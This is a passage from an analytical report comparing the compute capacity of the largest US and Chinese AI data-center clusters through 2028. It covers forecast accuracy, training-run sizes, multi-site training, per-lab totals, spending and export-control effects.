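The drop to 5.8 to 1 in 2027 depends on VNET tripling its capacity by September. A better guess for late 2027 is 9 to 1, because the remaining buildings seem likely to get Ascend 950DTs instead of 910Cs, which would give the campus about 250,000 H100e. If the new buildings stayed empty, the ratio would be 18 to 1. If Cedar Rapids and Goodnight were both delayed until 2028 and VNET met its schedule, Colossus 2 would still be the largest US cluster, with about 1.82 million H100e, and the ratio would be 4.7 to 1.

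SpaceXAI could also build faster than Epoch AI projects. If it adds the two gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects within a year, Colossus 2 would have over 3 million H100e even with today's chips.

For 2028, the table uses Fairwater because the larger Stargate campus in New Mexico is not due until the last day of the year. VNET's figure stays at 388,000 because Epoch AI gives no date for the campus's tenth and eleventh buildings. That figure is more plausible for the end of 2028 than for September 2027 because Huawei would have an extra year to make the chips.

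### If the Malaysian site counts as Chinese

The ratios above count chips by location. Counting them by user could add Nusajaya, where Epoch AI estimates 584,000 H100e, to the Chinese total, but US clusters would then have to be counted by user too. Three companies share Colossus 2, while OpenAI is the only listed user of Stargate Abilene, which has 1.02 million H100e. If ByteDance used all of Nusajaya, the ratio of Abilene to Nusajaya would be only 1.7 to 1.

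However, ByteDance's use of the whole site is unconfirmed. If the last four buildings are not yet running, Colossus 2 is 5 times as large as Nusajaya, not 2.5 times.

The November 2026 export rule makes it hard for Chinese developers to rent a site larger than Nusajaya. If Nusajaya stayed the same size and kept its Chinese users, the largest US site would be 3.9 times its size in late 2027 and 7.8 times its size at the end of 2028.

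### How earlier forecasts turned out

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five US sites would pass one gigawatt of facility power. One gigawatt of facility power corresponds to about 833 megawatts of IT power at the ratio Epoch AI assumes for Amazon, and 714 megawatts at the ratio it uses for most other owners.

| Site | Forecast date | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
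| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, "borderline" | Not reached, 636 MW of IT power in November | Over 8 months |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | Not reached, likely in 2027 | 8 to 14 months |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026, if the last two buildings are running | 4 months |

These forecasts looked only two to eight months ahead, and the delays were about as long as the forecast periods. Epoch AI expected the five sites to take a combined 23 months, and they have taken at least 49. Five sites are too few to establish a rule, but every error was a delay.

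Longer-range forecasts have been less accurate. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 gigawatts at the Wisconsin campus by late 2027. Microsoft has since redesigned the site, and the latest projection for that date is 737 megawatts of IT power, or at most about a gigawatt of facility power. Epoch AI had warned that its Fairwater figures were more speculative than the others.

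Forecasts of cluster size have been more accurate when the type of chip was known. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, which is within about 5 percent of the current estimate. Epoch AI has made large revisions where it had to guess the chip. In June it projected 3.5 million H100e for the QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, which would have made the late-2027 ratio 9 to 1 instead of 5.8 to 1. It also projected 310,000 H100e in 2027 for a separate campus that Google is building in the same city, but a month later its *Google Cedar Rapids* (2026) projected 816,000.

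Recent revisions have lowered the estimates for Chinese sites. The June data put Alibaba's Zhangbei campus at 130,000 H100e, which would make it the largest site in China today. A copy of Epoch AI's September data published by Globaia lists 213,211 of Nvidia's weak H20 chips there, equal to about 32,000 H100e. In November, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu campus from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e.

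The 2028 ratio would be lower than projected if American sites are delayed, and higher if the projections overestimate Chinese sites. A delay of eight to twelve months would leave most of the large American sites planned for 2028 unfinished at the end of the year. The largest would then be Cedar Rapids, with about 2.25 million H100e, or a partly finished Fairwater, with up to 3 million. If the largest Chinese site has 250,000 to 388,000 H100e, the ratio would be between 6 and 12 to 1. About 9 to 1 is therefore a better single guess for the end of 2028 than the 12 to 1 in the published projections.

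### Low and high cases for 2028

| Case | US site (H100e) | Chinese site (H100e) | Compute ratio | Main driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,251,000 | 517,000 | 4.4 to 1 | American sites slip, and Huawei puts 512,000 Ascend 960s in one cluster |
| Epoch AI's projections | 4,528,000 | 388,000 | 12 to 1 | Fairwater opens on time with Rubin chips, and VNET fills its campus |
| High | 5,100,000 | about 200,000 | about 25 to 1 | New Mexico opens on time, and Chinese chips go to many sites |
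| Rented campus | 4,528,000 | 1,200,000 | 3.8 to 1 | Washington licenses a new Rubin campus abroad for a Chinese developer |

For the US, the type of chip matters almost as much as the construction dates. If Microsoft had to fill the whole Fairwater campus with Blackwell chips, the site would have about 2.7 million H100e, and its ratio to VNET's campus would be 7 to 1 even if every building opened on time.

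The size of China's largest cluster depends mainly on how many of the country's chips go to one site. VNET's projected 388,000 H100e is over a quarter of what Huawei might produce in 2028, including its chips with slower memory. Fairwater's 4.5 million H100e is less than 5 percent of Nvidia's expected output that year. The United States can build several sites of Fairwater's size at once, while China would have to favor one customer over the others to build a large site.

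The low case requires a cluster of 512,000 Ascend 960s, which would take more than half of the chips that Huawei could make in 2028 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Huawei's chief chip scientist called about 200,000 chips a conservative size for the power available at a single Chinese site, so supplying enough power for half a million would also be difficult.

The ratio would be lowest, at under 2 to 1, with both late American sites and a licensed rental campus. This would require the US government to reverse its November rule.

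### Converting the ratio into time

Another measure of the gap is how long ago the largest US cluster passed the size of China's largest cluster today. The table combines Epoch AI's dates for past records with current estimates for each site.

| Chinese capacity (H100e) | Date reached | When the US record passed it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123,000, VNET | December 2025 | February 2025, Colossus 1 | 10 months |
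| 388,000, VNET | September 2027 (projected) | December 2025, New Carlisle | 20 months |
| 388,000, VNET | End of 2028, if chips are late | December 2025, New Carlisle | 3 years |
| 584,000, Nusajaya | October 2026 | March 2026, New Carlisle | 6 months |

The lag was ten months only in December 2025. No site in China has become larger since then, so the lag has grown by a month every month and is now 21 months. It would shrink slightly if VNET opened its new buildings on time.

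A ratio can also be converted directly into a lag. The American record doubled every seven months from 2024 to 2026, so a ratio of 12 to 1 corresponds to a lag of 7 × log₂(12), or about 25 months. Epoch AI's range for the growth rate gives a lag of 18 to 36 months. This conversion works only while the record keeps growing at that speed. Epoch AI expects it to grow by only about 50% in the next year, which is why the ratio for 2027 falls much more than the lag does.

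Leading Chinese models are much less than two years behind American ones. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, estimates that American systems are at least several months ahead. Anthropic attributes the small gap to Chinese talent, loopholes in the export rules and "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter controls, so it has an interest in that explanation. Still, the six-month lag for Nusajaya is closer to the gap between models than the 21-month lag for sites in China is, which suggests that rented chips matter.

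### The largest known training runs

No Chinese developer appears on Epoch AI's list of the eight largest known training runs, which *Power & grid demand* reproduces. The smallest run on the list, for Cursor's Composer 2.5, took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Tech Buzz China estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K3 took 2.4 × 10²⁵, which would put it just below the list. The largest run, for Grok 4, took about 21 times as much computation as that estimate for K3.

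That ratio probably contains two errors that work in opposite directions. The K3 estimate covers only pre-training, so K3's total should be higher and the ratio lower. But Grok 4 came out a year before K3, and American runs may have grown since, though the leading American developers have not published the size of their 2026 runs. McGuire writes that the computation used in the largest runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. If that growth continued, the largest American run when K3 came out would have taken about 2 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly 90 times the K3 estimate.

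Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023 and released in February 2024, took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, twice the estimate for K3. Measured by training compute, Chinese developers are therefore about two and a half years behind. Yet some commentators call K3 frontier-class, so the size of a training run has become a poor guide to how good a model is. Size still affects what a developer could do next, because an efficient method can usually be applied to a larger run too.

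### Training across several sites

A developer can link campuses to train one model, and may have to if training runs keep growing. Epoch AI and EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, forecast that a single leading run could need more than 4 gigawatts by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems. That is more than any one site Epoch AI tracks is expected to have at the end of 2028.

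Pre-training is hard to split between distant sites because the chips constantly exchange updates. Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia are about 1,000 kilometers apart, so light in an optical fiber takes about 5 milliseconds each way, much longer than an exchange within a building takes. The link between them also carries far less data than the networks inside either site. Developers can reduce the traffic by letting each site work alone for many steps before combining the results, but the model then usually learns a little less from each operation. Post-training is easier to divide because it needs much less of this exchange.

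Companies have so far linked campuses only for smaller runs, and the possible gains differ by company:

- Microsoft has built a dedicated network between its two Fairwater sites, which together have about 1.2 million H100e, a little less than Colossus 2. In mid-2028 they should have 5.3 million.
- Google has many medium-sized campuses close together. By Epoch AI's June data, four around Omaha and Lincoln, Nebraska, have about 510,000 H100e in total, and three around Columbus, Ohio, have about the same.
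- Amazon has 1.2 million H100e at its campuses in Indiana and Mississippi but hasn't shown that it can use them for one run.

The largest-site measure probably understates Google's training compute more than any other company's. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) called Colossus 1 the largest single cluster but left out Google, which they described as a "master of multi-datacenter-training".

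China could gain from linking sites too. VNET's campus, Huawei's at Horinger and Envision's building are all in central Inner Mongolia and have about 252,000 H100e in total. If they worked as one cluster, Colossus 2 would be about 6 times as large instead of 12. The national computing plan already includes fast links between hubs. Ownership is a harder problem, because VNET's customer, Huawei and Envision would all have to commit their chips to the same training run. The American companies with the most chips to link each own or rent all the sites they would use.

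### Chips that serve users

Companies use many of their chips to answer users' questions. The ratio for training alone therefore depends on how each side divides its chips:

training ratio = capacity ratio × (US share used for training ÷ Chinese share used for training)

Little is known about what share of their chips American and Chinese developers use for training. Anthropic projected that in 2026 training would cost more than twice as much as serving users, which would put its training share at about two thirds. DeepSeek is planning a 160,000-chip cluster for serving and has no current plan to train on it, according to TechNode. If American developers used two thirds of their chips for training and Chinese developers used half, the 12 to 1 ratio would become 16 to 1. If the shares were reversed, it would be 9 to 1.

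The division also changes from week to week, since a developer can move chips from serving users to a training run if it accepts slower service. This may be harder for Chinese developers, who have fewer chips to spare.

The gap is somewhat wider if chips are rated by how they perform rather than by their data sheets. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that a 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, while its data sheet implies 79 percent. At 60 percent, VNET's campus has about 97,000 H100e, and Colossus 2 has 15 times as much. By Tech Buzz China's ratios, H100e overstates the 950DT's training capacity by even more, so a campus that replaced its 910Cs with 950DTs would be less useful for training than its H100e rating suggests.

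### Whole labs

The table adds up the capacity of the sites that Epoch AI links to each developer, including speculative links, plus the capacity Anthropic rents at the Colossus sites.

| Developer | Capacity found (H100e) | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 2.2 million | 14 of its own US sites |
| Anthropic | about 2.0 million | Amazon's three campuses, Colossus 1, part of Colossus 2, Lake Mariner |
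| OpenAI | 1.2 to 2.6 million | Abilene and one Microsoft site, plus up to 1.4 million shared with Microsoft |
| ByteDance | up to 700,000 | All of Nusajaya and VNET's Ulanqab campus |
| Alibaba | 32,000 | Zhangbei only |
| DeepSeek | about 10,000 | 16,000 Huawei chips, not counting its Nvidia chips |

ByteDance comes closest of the Chinese developers, but Google and Anthropic each have about three times its capacity, if ByteDance uses all of both sites. The gap for the others is much larger, though the figures in the last two rows are far too low. Alibaba is one of China's largest cloud companies and must have many chips that Epoch AI hasn't located, and DeepSeek has not disclosed its Nvidia hardware. Even DeepSeek's full order of 160,000 Ascend chips would add only 81,000 H100e, about a third of what Anthropic rents at Colossus 2.

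The American totals are also too low. Much of the Google figure comes from the June data, and Epoch AI has since doubled its estimate for one site in that data, in Pryor, Oklahoma. The three American developers together have at least 5.4 million H100e. ChinaTalk estimated that all Chinese companies combined have 2.8 million, including rented chips, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

### Spending and national totals

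In December 2025, McGuire estimated that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on data centers as their Chinese competitors, and cited a Goldman Sachs projection that the ratio would reach nine by 2027. These figures cover only capital spending, so they leave out what Chinese companies pay to rent chips in Malaysia.

Chinese companies also get less for their money when they buy domestic chips. Huawei's older 910B offered the same value as the H100 when it was new, at a third of the speed and a third of the price, according to Epoch AI. At recent prices, Huawei's 950DT costs about $74,000 per H100e and Nvidia's B300 about $16,000. If US companies spent seven times as much on B300s as Chinese companies spent on 950DTs, they would get more than thirty times the computing capacity. Chinese companies can get more for their money by importing or renting Nvidia chips, which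 helps explain why they still go to such trouble to get them.

National totals are the least certain of these comparisons. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold 20.2 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. If ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million for Chinese companies is right, the rest of the world had at least six times as much. Adding the 23 million H100e that Nvidia should sell in 2026 raises the ratio to about 14, though many of those chips are not yet running. Both ratios cover the whole world outside China, so the ratio for the United States alone is lower.

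A country's total compute matters more for how many people can use AI and how many experiments researchers can run than for the size of the largest model. According to Anthropic's paper, developers discover more efficient training methods by running experiments, so a country with more chips can expect to find more such methods.

### Published forecasts of the ratio

Most published forecasts compare what Nvidia and Huawei produce in a year, not what either country has installed.

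| Source | What it compares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Nvidia's output to Huawei's | 26 to 1 in 2026, about 100 to 1 in 2028 with Chinese memory only |
| McGuire, middle case | Nvidia's output to Huawei's | Over 33 to 1 in 2026, about 100 to 1 in 2027 |
| McGuire, generous to Huawei | Nvidia's output to Huawei's | 25 to 1 in 2026, 50 to 1 in 2027 |
| A study cited by Anthropic | All US computing capacity to China's, if export controls tighten | About 11 to 1 |

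The first three rows agree fairly well, although McGuire wrote about a year before 2026 ended and assumed quite different chip counts. McGuire's generous case assumes Huawei makes two million chips in 2026, while Epoch AI expects 1.5 million. Their ratios of Huawei's output to Nvidia's are still similar, partly because Epoch AI also expects Nvidia to make fewer chips than McGuire does.

The output ratios are much higher than the ratio between the largest sites because Chinese companies still have chips they imported or smuggled in earlier years, and because they can put a larger share of their chips at one site. The older chips matter less as they wear out or become outdated, so a rise in the output ratio toward 100 to 1 tends to raise the site ratio over time, even if VNET's expansion briefly lowers it in 2027.

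Anthropic's ratio of 11 to 1 is close to the current ratio between the largest sites, but probably by coincidence. Anthropic's figure compares whole countries and assumes a policy that was not in place when the paper came out in May. The November rule on remote access has since made that assumption more realistic by tightening the controls.

Older forecasts got the direction right. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) predicted that the controls would matter more as clusters grew, because Chinese companies would need about 300,000 Ascend 910Cs to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. That comparison is still fair, since the 910Cs would provide about 237,000 H100e and the B200s about 250,000. VNET's and Huawei's campuses in Inner Mongolia have about 267,000 Ascend 910Cs between them, so even combined they would fall a little short of the American cluster in RAND's example.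 Colossus 2 is now about six times the size of that cluster. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also expected SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028.

None of these forecasts shows the gap closing by 2028. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's output would be more than 20 times Huawei's output of chips made with Chinese memory through 2028, even at the edges of its uncertainty ranges. In its optimistic scenario, Chinese memory makers expand very quickly and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, a huge increase but less than Nvidia is expected to sell in 2026.
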